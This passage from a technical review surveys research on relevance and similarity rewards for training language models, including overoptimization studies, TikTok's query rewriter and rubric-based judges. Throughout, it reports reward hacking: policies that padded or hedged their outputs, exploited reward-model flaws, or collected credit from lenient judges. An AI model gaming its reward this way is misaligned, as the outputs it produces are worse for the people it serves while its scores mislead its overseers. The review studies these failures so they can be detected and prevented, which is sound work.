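Mao and colleagues keep the original data but change the order in which the model learns from it. They treat a score as the sum of a part that depends on the answer alone and a part that depends on the question and answer together. For each pair of answers, they look for a number *d* such that

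average of σ(gap under question *x* − *d*) = 1/2,

where σ converts a gap in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The average runs over many questions, and a question counts for more if it is more likely to have produced these two answers. Subtracting *d* leaves a pair that is a toss-up until somebody specifies the question, so *d* is the prompt-independent part of the gap. Suppose the gap is 3 under the pair's own question and 1 and 2 under two others, and all three questions count equally. Then *d* is 2, and only 1 point of the 3-point lead depends on the question.

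Training uses the pairs with a small *d* first and postpones the rest. This stops the model from reinforcing a habit, such as favoring length, that already gets the postponed pairs right. The researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model on data where 80% of the preferred answers were longer, and their method raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. They then added pairs with reversed labels and a line in the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer. Accuracy fell to 46.4% with plain training but was 51.6% with their method, about the same as plain training without the added pairs. Since guessing would score about 50%, the test illustrates the mechanism but didn't produce a useful reward model. Larger models did much better.

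Real scores may not split neatly into a sum, so Mao and colleagues use *d* only to choose training pairs and don't use the question-dependent part as a reward.

### Predicting the question from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a reader should be able to guess the question from a relevant answer. Ragas uses the same idea but writes out a question, whereas Lu and colleagues train a small model, the decoder, to predict a numerical representation of the question from a representation of the answer. The larger the decoder's error, the less the answer seems to match the question. Each of the 20,000 training questions had four answers from different sources. These answers share a subject but vary in style, so the decoder learns mostly about the subject.

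In 87.7% of cases, the decoder gave an answer people had preferred a better match score than a longer or more flattering rewrite of it. But it gave preferred answers a better score than rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. When both answers are on topic, a better match to the question doesn't predict which one people prefer. This supports the earlier case for treating topicality as a minimum requirement.

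Lu and colleagues then added the decoder's error to the training of a 9-billion-parameter reward model. To test it, they made two longer versions of the preferred answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly off it. The plain reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, and the new one did so 64.2% of the time. In another test, where 50% would mean no preference between longer and shorter versions of an answer, the plain model scored 24.6% and the new one 48.0%. These figures are rough because they come from the helpfulness part of a set of only 300 pairs. Even at 64.2%, the new model would fail to penalize a lot of off-topic drift.

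The method has trouble with refusals, which can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the user asked. The researchers switched the signal off for about 7% of training pairs to limit this, but accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. They also warn that the signal may favor false but on-topic answers, and they rely on the preference data to correct this.

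All three groups reported RewardBench results, using different models and data, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Plain reward model | Trained with answers to other questions | Study's newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 80.6% | 84.2% | – |
| Mao and colleagues | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Lu and colleagues | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

Adding mismatched answers helped in every study, which is fairly strong evidence for a simple remedy. Its side effects are less predictable. In the original study, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety questions and fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to another type of reward model, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0% on safety and rose from 82.9% to 91.4% on reasoning. A developer who uses the method should check both categories.

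### Adding an unrelated sentence

An answer can also be mostly relevant but contain some irrelevant material. Tamber and colleagues tested how an embedding model, a reranker and a reward model handle this. They argue that search and reward researchers have been studying the same weaknesses separately, because all these models give a text a score that someone may try to raise.

The researchers added random sentences from the web and Wikipedia to good texts and counted how often this raised the score. For the embedding model and the reranker, the good texts were passages with the top grade in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tests. For the reward model, they were preferred answers from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

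The remedy was to show each model padded texts during training and apply a penalty whenever one outscored its original:

penalty = max(0, score with the added sentence − original score)².

A padded text that scores 0.3 above the original adds 0.09 to the training loss, and one that scores lower adds nothing. A combined version of the training also covered several kinds of small text edits. The table shows how often an unrelated sentence raised the score.

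| Model | Plain training | Trained against added sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 31.2% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Reranker | 21.1% | 0.20% | 0.32% |
| Reward model | 2.33% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The reward model did best by far, but it was also the largest of the three, with 3 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion for the reranker, and it was tested on different texts. The table therefore doesn't prove that learning from preferences makes a model better at spotting irrelevant material. The embedding model improved least with training, perhaps because a single embedding loses the details needed to spot such material.

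Even a rate of 2.33% gives a policy many chances to raise its score by padding. If each padded version of an answer independently had that chance of scoring higher, at least one of 100 versions would do so about 90% of the time. At a rate of 0.03%, this falls to about 3%. These figures are only a rough guide because real failures aren't independent, since some answers are easier to pad than others.

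A reward model could pass the test without reading the question, by checking only whether the answer is coherent. A sentence about railways stands out in an answer about goldfish even to a reader who hasn't seen the question. The model therefore needs the swapped-question test too.

Protection against added sentences didn't reliably extend to other weaknesses, or vice versa. For example, training the reranker against simple spelling and word-order changes left it slightly more likely to reward an unrelated sentence (23.0%, up from 21.1%). The reward model was much weaker against a program that searched for small edits to a rejected answer. Given many attempts, the program got the rejected answer to outscore the preferred one in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of edit. After the combined training, the program still succeeded in 63% to 97% of cases, though it needed more edits. The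 training lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

### Reinforcement learning with the hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether the combined training affected policies trained with the reward model. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with either the plain reward model or a hardened one, using two settings of β, the weight on the drift penalty. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

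With β at 0.01, the judge preferred the policy trained on the moderately hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained on the plain one in 42.6%. With β at 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. More strongly hardened reward models gave similar results, and all these differences were statistically significant. The policies trained on hardened reward models also tended to drift less from the starting model, which fits the explanation that they found fewer flaws to exploit.

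The gains are small, and they depend on a single LLM judge. The combined training covered much more than irrelevant sentences, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from training on those sentences. The comparison also didn't measure whether the answers stayed closer to the question. It is better evidence for making reward models harder to exploit in general than for training them on relevance.

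## Training a model on a similarity or relevance score

Several teams have trained models on similarity and relevance scores, with mixed results. Simple arithmetic shows how such training can go wrong.

### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Suppose that similarity to the question and usefulness to the asker both follow a bell curve across the answers a policy writes, and that their correlation is 0.6. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages,

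usefulness = 0.6 × similarity + 0.8 × other qualities,

where the other qualities have nothing to do with similarity. A developer has the policy write 16 answers and keeps the most similar one. On average, that answer's similarity is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and its other qualities are no better or worse than usual. Its usefulness is therefore 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations above the mean. That is a large gain from a crude score, and it keeps growing if the policy writes more answers.

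Now suppose the policy starts to restate the question in 1% of its answers, as goldfish answer A does, and that the usefulness of a restatement is 2 standard deviations below the mean. A restatement is more similar to the question than any ordinary answer, so it gets the highest score whenever it appears.

| Answers to choose from | Usefulness of the winner, no restatements | Chance that a restatement appears | Usefulness of the winner, with restatements |
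|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 4% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 63% | −0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | Almost 100% | −2.00 |

The developer still gains something with 16 answers, but with 100, a random pick would be better. The developer can't tell this from the similarity scores, because the winner's similarity goes up in every row.

Training can raise similarity much more than a developer can by picking from 16 answers. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so if the reward is similarity measured in standard deviations, the whole bell curve of similarity scores moves up by 1/β. With β at 0.2, the average answer becomes 5 standard deviations more similar to the question. The starting model would write an answer that similar less than once in three million attempts, so a correlation between similarity and usefulness measured on its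 ordinary answers is very little evidence of whether such an answer is useful.

### Overoptimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern in reward models in 2022. As Kim and Seo (2024) summarize it in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, the proxy reward (the score used in training) keeps rising, while the gold reward (a better measure used to check the result) levels off or falls. Gao and colleagues used another reward model to supply the gold reward because it was hard to get from people.

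A later result shows that training on a reward model's scores can produce longer answers that people rate lower. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the scores of a general reward model, GRM-llama-3B. By step 60, the policy was writing answers as long as the limit of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) allowed. The trained policy's answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 before training. GPT-4 rated them 3.99 out of 5 on average, up from 3.59 for the untrained model. But when four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, they gave the trained policy an average of 2.55 and the untrained model 3.21.

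The reward model and GPT-4 both seem to give long answers higher scores, so GPT-4's ratings showed an improvement even though people thought the answers had become worse. A gold reward is useful only if it doesn't have the same errors as the proxy.

### Question similarity, length and repetition

Kim and Seo ran the most direct test of question similarity as a reward. They wanted to know whether a few simple measurements could do the work of a learned reward model, and they used four:

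- **Length** is the number of words in the answer divided by 100.
- **Variety** is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the number of all three-word sequences. It falls when the answer repeats itself.
- **Question similarity** is a dot product of embeddings from Contriever.
- **Reference similarity** also uses Contriever.

The full reward depends on the type of question:

open-ended question: reward = length × variety × question similarity

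closed-ended question: reward = variety × rescaled reference similarity

The rescaling gives reference similarity the same range as the length score. GPT-4 sorted the questions into open-ended and closed-ended. For example, "How can I make a good first impression?" is open-ended, and a question about how many *Fast and Furious* films exist is closed-ended. Kim and Seo checked a sample of 100 questions and agreed with about 83% of GPT-4's decisions.

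The researchers trained policies on two datasets, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm, for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, the policy answered 805 test prompts, and they scored the answers with both the proxy reward and a gold reward from StarlingRM-34B, an open reward model. They computed the rank correlation between the two scores over training. A value of 1 means that whenever the proxy rose, the gold reward rose too.

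| Proxy reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × variety × question similarity | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full reward, with references for closed-ended questions | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Question similarity alone did not raise the gold reward. Kim and Seo report that it behaved much like length alone, but they give no figures for it. It helped only when they multiplied it by the other two measurements.

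Each of these correlations is based on about ten versions of a single policy, so it shows that the two scores rose together, but not that the proxy can distinguish good answers from bad ones. On RewardBench, the product of length, variety and question similarity picked the better of two answers only 45.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy was 83.5% on easy chat comparisons and 32.5% on hard ones. Such a crude score can probably still improve a policy whose main fault is that its answers lack detail.

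The gold reward also came from a model, trained on feedback from other AI systems, and Kim and Seo acknowledge that it may not match what people want. GPT-4 supplied the win rates in the next table, so they don't come from people either.

### What the policies gained and lost

For AlpacaFarm, Kim and Seo also measured how well each policy still performed other tasks. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with fixed instructions, and scored outputs by word overlap with reference outputs. GPT-4 judged which sentences in the policies' chat answers were relevant to the question.

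| Policy | Win rate in chat | Relevant sentences | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × variety | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × variety × question similarity | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Full reward | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| Full reward, question types assigned at random | 34.8% | 82.6% | 28.4 |
| Gold reward model used directly | 44.0% | 87.3% | 17.3 |

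Adding question similarity to the reward did not improve the win rate in chat (41.6% without it and 41.5% with it), but it limited the harm that rewarding length did to the relevance of the answers and to performance on the other tasks. Every trained policy still wrote a smaller share of relevant sentences than the untrained model, though the drop was slight when the reward included similarity.

The drop from 34.9 to 22.6 on other tasks is partly due to length, since a long output overlaps less with a short reference. But some of the low scores reflected worse answers. When asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the policy trained with question similarity gave a longer list that included "honoring" and "praising", which are closer to synonyms. The policy trained on the full reward gave three reasonable answers, starting with "denigrating". Training directly on the gold reward model also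 lowered the score, to 17.3, so similarity isn't the only reward that causes such losses.

The goldfish answers show why closed-ended questions need a different reward. "Yes, goldfish do grow" has four words and, in the earlier example with three-number embeddings, a question similarity of 0.64. Its open-ended reward is 0.04 × 1 × 0.64, or about 0.03. The restatement in answer A has six words and a similarity of 1, so it gets 0.06. The care guide in D has 76 words, so even with a similarity of only 0.4 it would get 0.30, about ten times as much as the short correct answer. Multiplying by length keeps the restatement from scoring highest, but only because the longest answer does instead. With B as the reference, the closed-ended reward ranks B first and the false answer C last among the three short answers.

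Multiplying the measurements worked better than adding them. With the full reward, adding them led to longer answers (199 tokens compared with 165), a slightly lower win rate and a lower score on other tasks (31.4 compared with 34.9). When the measurements are added, a policy can make up for low similarity by writing more. Multiplying them makes this harder because low similarity also reduces the reward for each extra word.

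The full reward takes little compute and was competitive with some learned reward models. On Anthropic-HH, the policy trained with it beat one trained with UltraRM-13B, a strong open reward model, on two of three benchmarks. However, Kim and Seo tested only general helpfulness, leaving open whether the reward works for safety and reasoning.

### A search rewriter that learned to hedge

Relevance models can be exploited too, and TikTok's search team has documented a case in a working product. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model that rewrites the queries people enter just after watching a video, using that video to work out what they probably want. The rewritten query then helps rank the results.

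Nobody can write down the ideal rewrite, so the team used the search engine's own relevance model to score each one. The relevance model compares the rewrite with three groups of videos: ones that people often clicked, ones that they saw but ignored, and five picked at random. If *P*, *N* and *R* are the average scores for the three groups, the reward is

(*P*^1.1 / *N*) × (*P* / *R*)^0.05,

with limits on very high and very low values. A rewrite does well if it matches the clicked videos and not the ignored ones. The random videos count for little because almost any sensible rewrite beats them. For each search, the policy writes 30 rewrites, and training makes the two best more likely and the two worst less likely.

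During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward kept improving. The policy had learned to add hedging clauses that mentioned several things the person might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to texts that share words with a video, and the clicked videos covered more of these possible meanings than the ignored ones did. Hedging therefore raised *P* and left *N* almost unchanged. A 10% increase in *P*, for example, would raise the reward by about 12%.

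A length limit made the problem worse. The system cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens, and the relevance model received only what remained, so a policy was not penalized for rambling past the limit.

The team answered with a penalty that multiplies the reward by

min(25 / *L*, 1)^0.05 × 0.98 if the limit cut the rewrite off,

where *L* is the length in tokens. A rewrite that finishes by itself within 25 tokens loses nothing. The worst case, a rewrite cut off at 30 tokens, loses only about 3% of its reward. That can be enough to matter, because training depends on which rewrites of the same search score best, and their scores are often close.

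To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained two versions on the same week of data and evaluated them on the following week:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 82% | 38% |
| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The version with the penalty also scored higher on relevance. This is only one pair of training runs, but it suggests that hedging wasn't a good way to raise the score. Training had reinforced hedging because it raised the score a little, and a small penalty was enough to move the model toward better answers.

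Separate measurements, including average length and the share of rewrites cut off, revealed the problem. The reward could not have revealed it, since it was rising the whole time. The team now retrains the model every week and deploys a new version only if the reward measurements improve and the separate ones stay within set bounds. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed, and three of the four that failed did so only on the separate measurements.

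With these protections, the relevance reward worked. In live tests, people had to change their search significantly less often when the system used the rewrites. The clicks probably helped, because they tied the reward to what people had chosen, which a relevance model alone would not have done. The setting is also narrower than answering questions, because a rewrite has at most 30 tokens and the person searching never reads it.

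### References that are one good answer among many

A reference answer gives the policy a fixed target, which should make it harder to earn reward with empty text. Whether it helps depends on how the reward compares the policy's answer with the reference.

Besides the general reward model, Li and colleagues trained policies on three rewards that compare the answer with a reference and don't take the question as input. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words shared by the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in the two texts. The third, PrefBERT, is a small model they trained on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5. It predicts the rating from the reference and the answer together.

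The prompts came from three collections of questions and instructions that call for long answers, including Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five". The table shows average ratings out of 5. People rated only the larger models.

| Reward | GPT-4, 1.5-billion model | GPT-4, 3-billion model | People, 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
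| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated both models worse after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore than without it. People rated the larger model about as good after training as before. The smaller model declined most, and it declined more when trained on BERTScore, which compares embeddings, than on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

Training with PrefBERT improved both models. The table probably understates its overall human rating, which is given as 3.36, because its ratings on the three collections are all 3.5 to 3.6 and an average can't be lower than every number in it. People gave 51% of its answers a 4 or 5, compared with 38% for the untrained model, but the 51% has the same problem.

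Li and colleagues noticed that the BERTScore reward rose by only about 0.25 during training, and the ROUGE-L reward by 0.05, and they suggest that the signal was too weak to learn from. Because they trained with GRPO, a more likely explanation is that the signal was strong enough but favored trivial differences in wording. GRPO takes the gap between each answer's reward and the average for its prompt, then divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Rewards of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87 therefore push the policy exactly as hard as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

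The policies' answers fit this explanation. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, the policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give a stock definition of each technology instead. Such definitions probably share many words with any reference on the subject.

The references were also part of the problem. Li and colleagues trained other copies of the models to imitate the references, and GPT-4 rated the results at only 2.57 and 2.59. They attributed the low scores partly to casual and sometimes wrong answers from Reddit. PrefBERT used the same references and still did well, presumably because it had learned from the quality ratings which differences from a reference matter.

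### Tibetan headlines and translations

Embedding similarity worked better in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, where Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model to write Tibetan headlines and to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They first trained it to imitate 5,000 examples, so that it could produce usable text. Then they rewarded its outputs with

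1.5 × rescaled reference similarity + 1 if the output keeps to the right language.

The rescaling sets every similarity below a minimum to zero and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1. A simple rule uses the characters' script to check the language.

On translation, this raised average similarity from 0.56 to 0.72. It also raised BLEU, a word-overlap score that played no part in the reward, from 0.40 to 0.45. The more demanding comparison is with a model that imitated all the available examples:

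| | Headlines, similarity reward | Headlines, imitation | Translation, similarity reward | Translation, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Preferred by GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 45.1 | 44.2 | 47.0 | 41.8 |

The similarity reward did better on headlines and clearly worse on translation, although in translation it preserved more of the model's Chinese. This could be because a headline can be good in many different ways, while a translation has to carry over particular details, which embeddings tend to blur. But the two tasks also had different data.

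In the first row, the policy trained to raise similarity surprisingly produced outputs less similar to the references than those of the model that copied them. Reinforcement learning made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, and it stopped far short of the highest similarity it could have reached, so overoptimization had little chance to appear. The results are good evidence that a small amount of similarity training can help, but they leave open what more training would do.

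Zhang and colleagues included the language check because a multilingual embedding can give high scores to text that mixes languages. They tested its effect with a reward that also included BLEU. Removing the check lowered average similarity from 0.62 to 0.23, and they report that the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Similarity ended well below where it had been at the start of training, so the policy doesn't appear to have been exploiting the similarity score. The check may have helped as much by keeping training stable as by preventing that kind of exploitation.

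### Short answers with one right result

References should be most trustworthy when a question has a single correct answer. Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) make a strong claim about such questions in a workshop paper, *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*. They rewarded a policy based on a weighted distance between the embeddings of its answer and the correct one. On one reasoning task, it performed as well as a policy that received the true reward. If this holds more widely, developers could use reinforcement learning wherever they have example answers but no program to check new ones. However, the result covers only one task, and programs can already check the answers to many reasoning tasks.

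Other evidence for short answers is weaker. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to match GPT-4o-mini's answers on five simple tasks. The reward was the cosine similarity between the two models' answers, with negative values set to zero. Partial credit helped in practice. The similarity reward rose on all five tasks, while a reward given only for exactly correct outputs stayed near zero because the policy almost never produced one.

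But Plashchinsky reports only the reward and other measurements from training, with no separate test of whether the outputs were right. In the antonym task, the average reward reached 0.7 to 0.8. Word embeddings often place opposites fairly close together, because people use them in similar sentences, so a policy could earn some of that reward with words that aren't antonyms. In another task, the policy had to turn a positive sentence into a negative one. Its reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while its outputs became almost completely predictable. This could be the failure Plashchinsky warns about, in which generic responses score well without doing the task.

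### Patches and critiques

Developers can also have a language model compare the output with the reference, which takes more compute but lets them ask a more precise question. In code repair, the reference is an engineer's patch, and developers can ask the judge model whether the policy's patch does the same thing. The probability that the judge assigns to "yes" can serve as the reward. Developers also need a rule that gives zero reward to a patch that leaves the code unchanged. Most patches change only a few lines, so the original code closely resembles the repaired code, and returning it could earn reward in the same way as restating a question instead of answering it.

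Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used human critiques as references to train models that judge other models' answers. Such a judge reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the judge picks correctly, which it can do half the time by guessing. Even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices. Wang and colleagues therefore also rewarded the judge for making the same points as the human critique.

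They considered several ways to score the match. Recall is the share of the human's points that appear in the critique. Precision is the share of the critique's points that the human also made. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In a test on 49 critiques, recall identified sound ones most accurately. When Gemini 2.5 Pro matched all the points, recall was right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for F1. The researchers still trained with F1 because recall tended to cause reward hacking.

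For example, suppose the human made two points. A critique that lists twenty faults, including those two, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. A critique that makes only one of the two points has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Long lists of faults are presumably rare when nobody has trained for recall, so recall looks like the better measure there, but using it as a reward would encourage a model to keep adding complaints.

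Their final reward also limits how much similarity can add. A judge gets nothing for picking the wrong answer, regardless of its critique. It gets 1 for picking the right answer, plus a fixed bonus if F1 is above 0.5, so raising F1 from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't increase the reward. On held-out comparisons, both models they trained this way did better than copies trained on the choice alone.

### What separates the successes from the failures

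| Reward | What the output is compared with | Other parts of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question similarity (Kim and Seo) | The question | None | No gain |
| The same, multiplied | The question | Length, variety | Better chat, worse on other tasks |
| The same, by question type | The question or a reference | Length, variety | Better chat, no loss |
| Relevance model (Wen and colleagues) | Videos people clicked or ignored | Length penalty, added later | Exploited, then useful |
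| ROUGE-L, BERTScore (Li and colleagues) | A reference | None | No better or worse |
| PrefBERT (Li and colleagues) | A reference | None | Better |
| Embedding similarity (Zhang and colleagues) | A reference | Language check | Better headlines, weaker translations |
| Matching critiques (Wang and colleagues) | A human critique | Correct choice | Better |

These experiments differ in too many ways for any single factor to explain the pattern. A trusted reference seems to help, but the evidence isn't clear-cut. When Kim and Seo switched closed-ended questions to references, they also stopped rewarding length on those questions, and either change could have prevented the losses. Training on BERTScore failed even though every prompt had a reference. A reference probably helps most when nearly all good answers resemble it, as with a question that has one right answer.

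These results don't show whether false answers became more common during training. That is a large gap, because embedding similarity is known to miss false answers that are worded almost the same as the reference.

Short outputs leave less room for padding, and most of the better results for embedding similarity come from headlines, sentences or brief answers. But TikTok's rewriter learned to pad even within 30 tokens, so keeping outputs short does more to limit the damage from reward hacking than to prevent it.

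Stopping early also helps, but it can make a bad reward look good. When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps before it began to fall. They point out that an earlier study that found length to be an effective reward stopped after 400 steps at most. No number of steps is safe for every project, since the policy trained on GRM-llama-3B reached its length limit by step 60. Drift from the starting model would be a better guide, but few of these papers report it.

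The most common feature of the successes is a second check alongside similarity. The script rule, the correct choice and the repetition measure each cover something that similarity does not measure. PrefBERT is the main exception, but it was trained on quality ratings, so it never measured similarity alone. However, someone has to think of a check before it can be added to the reward. TikTok's team added its length penalty only after the policy had spent weeks learning to hedge, which the team discovered because it was also tracking metrics that the policy was not being trained to improve.

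## Building a relevance reward and testing it before use

Before the main training run, a developer can test a relevance reward for weaknesses by scoring answers written to fool it, then briefly training a model on it. Both tests need labeled answers, so the first step is to write instructions for the labelers.

### Write a narrative and a scale for each type of question

Each question needs a narrative covering who is asking, what they already know and what would help them. One scale won't fit every question, because the best response to some isn't a direct answer.

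| Type of question | Example | Top grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual | Do goldfish grow? | Gives the right answer | Answers something else |
| Open-ended | How do I look after a goldfish? | Covers the main points | Covers none of them |
| False premise | Why do goldfish have a three-second memory? | Corrects the premise | Explains the false claim |
| Ambiguous | How big a tank do I need? | Asks which fish, or covers the main cases | Guesses without saying so |
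| Harmful | How do I poison a neighbor's fish? | Declines | Gives instructions |

The scale for factual questions also has to include "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. With those values, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the policy has more than a 10% chance of being right. A developer who wants the policy to decline when that chance is below 50% should set the reward for "I don't know" to 0.5.

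Open-ended questions work better with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that question should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models write a rubric for each question and a third merge them into at most 25 points, each marked required or optional. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and up to 0.2 more for the optional ones, but the optional points count only if it covers every required one. If a rubric has four required and two optional points, an answer with three required and both optional points gets 0.6, while one with all four required points and one optional point gets 0.9. This stops a policy from making up for a missing required point with optional ones.

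### Sample questions that include the awkward cases

Questions from real users are the best source, but a random sample will contain few of the difficult types. If 2% of questions have a false premise, a sample of 300 will include about six, which is too few for a reliable measurement. Sixty questions of each type would be more informative. The developer can then weight the results by how common each type is.

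Real questions need some sorting. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from chat logs, but many of the questions it picked were poor. They instead had a model write new questions, using both real questions and fact-seeking questions as examples.

The answers should come from the starting model and a few others, so that the set includes bad answers. The developer should set aside about a third of the questions, with all their answers, for the final tests. Splitting by answer instead would let a scorer do well by memorizing questions.

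### Have two assessors label each answer

Two people should independently label every answer for topicality, correctness and usefulness. Their agreement, measured by kappa, shows whether the instructions are clear enough. The developer should keep both labels, because a disagreement can point to a vague narrative or an unclear grade boundary. If the answer itself is borderline, 0.5 is a fair training target.

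Asking for very precise labels doesn't help much. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), two people marked errors in each of 300 answers. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given part of a sentence contained irrelevant material.

Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65. At that rate, two labels for each of four answers to 300 questions would take 240 hours and cost about $4,000. Assigning a simple grade should take less time.

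### Choose a scorer

Three alternatives to embedding similarity use more information about what makes an answer good.

**A relevance model trained on marked errors.** Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The relevance model gave each part of a sentence +1 or −1, and agreed with the human labels 69.6% of the time. In a sample of 20 mistakes, all involved background information, which is also where people are likely to disagree. The policy was T5-large, a small model even in 2023, so the work is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows clearly how relevance can conflict with other goals:

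| Weight on relevance | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged accurate | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

Giving the relevance reward a higher weight made answers shorter and more direct, but they left out more and contained more errors, apparently because the policy relied less on its source passages. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the sources.

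The reward also sums over all parts of the answer, which can encourage padding. With a weight of 0.3, an answer with two relevant parts earns 0.6, while one with 12 relevant and 8 irrelevant parts earns 0.3 × (12 − 8) = 1.2. Averaging over the parts would remove this incentive but would favor very short answers.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores each sentence by how much the answer's running score changes when that sentence is added. The model learns from choices between whole answers, so it doesn't need detailed labels. It beat a standard reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench. In one example from the paper, it gave a low score to a complaint about school at the end of some useful advice.

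One example doesn't show that the model detects irrelevance in general, since its training labels record only which answer people preferred. The results also depended on how the method split the text and combined the scores, and a simpler way of combining them did worse than a standard reward model. Qiu and colleagues tested only reward models with 8 billion parameters.

A rubric applied by an LLM judge can specify the fact an answer needs, which question similarity can't do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such rewards remain during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models then checked the judge's decisions.

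With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of newly earned credit early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 33% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, and in 21% it was only on the right topic. A judge making the second mistake might mark the criterion "says that goldfish keep growing throughout life" as met by any sentence about goldfish and growth.

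A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. On medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the checkers preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so the policy had little reason to leave anything out. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't prove that this caused the decline, and their checkers were all models. Still, a rubric should include some criteria that an answer can fail by adding material.

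*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing flawed rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that the policy has no fixed checklist to exploit.

| Scorer | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | One run of a small model per answer | Restatements and false near-copies |
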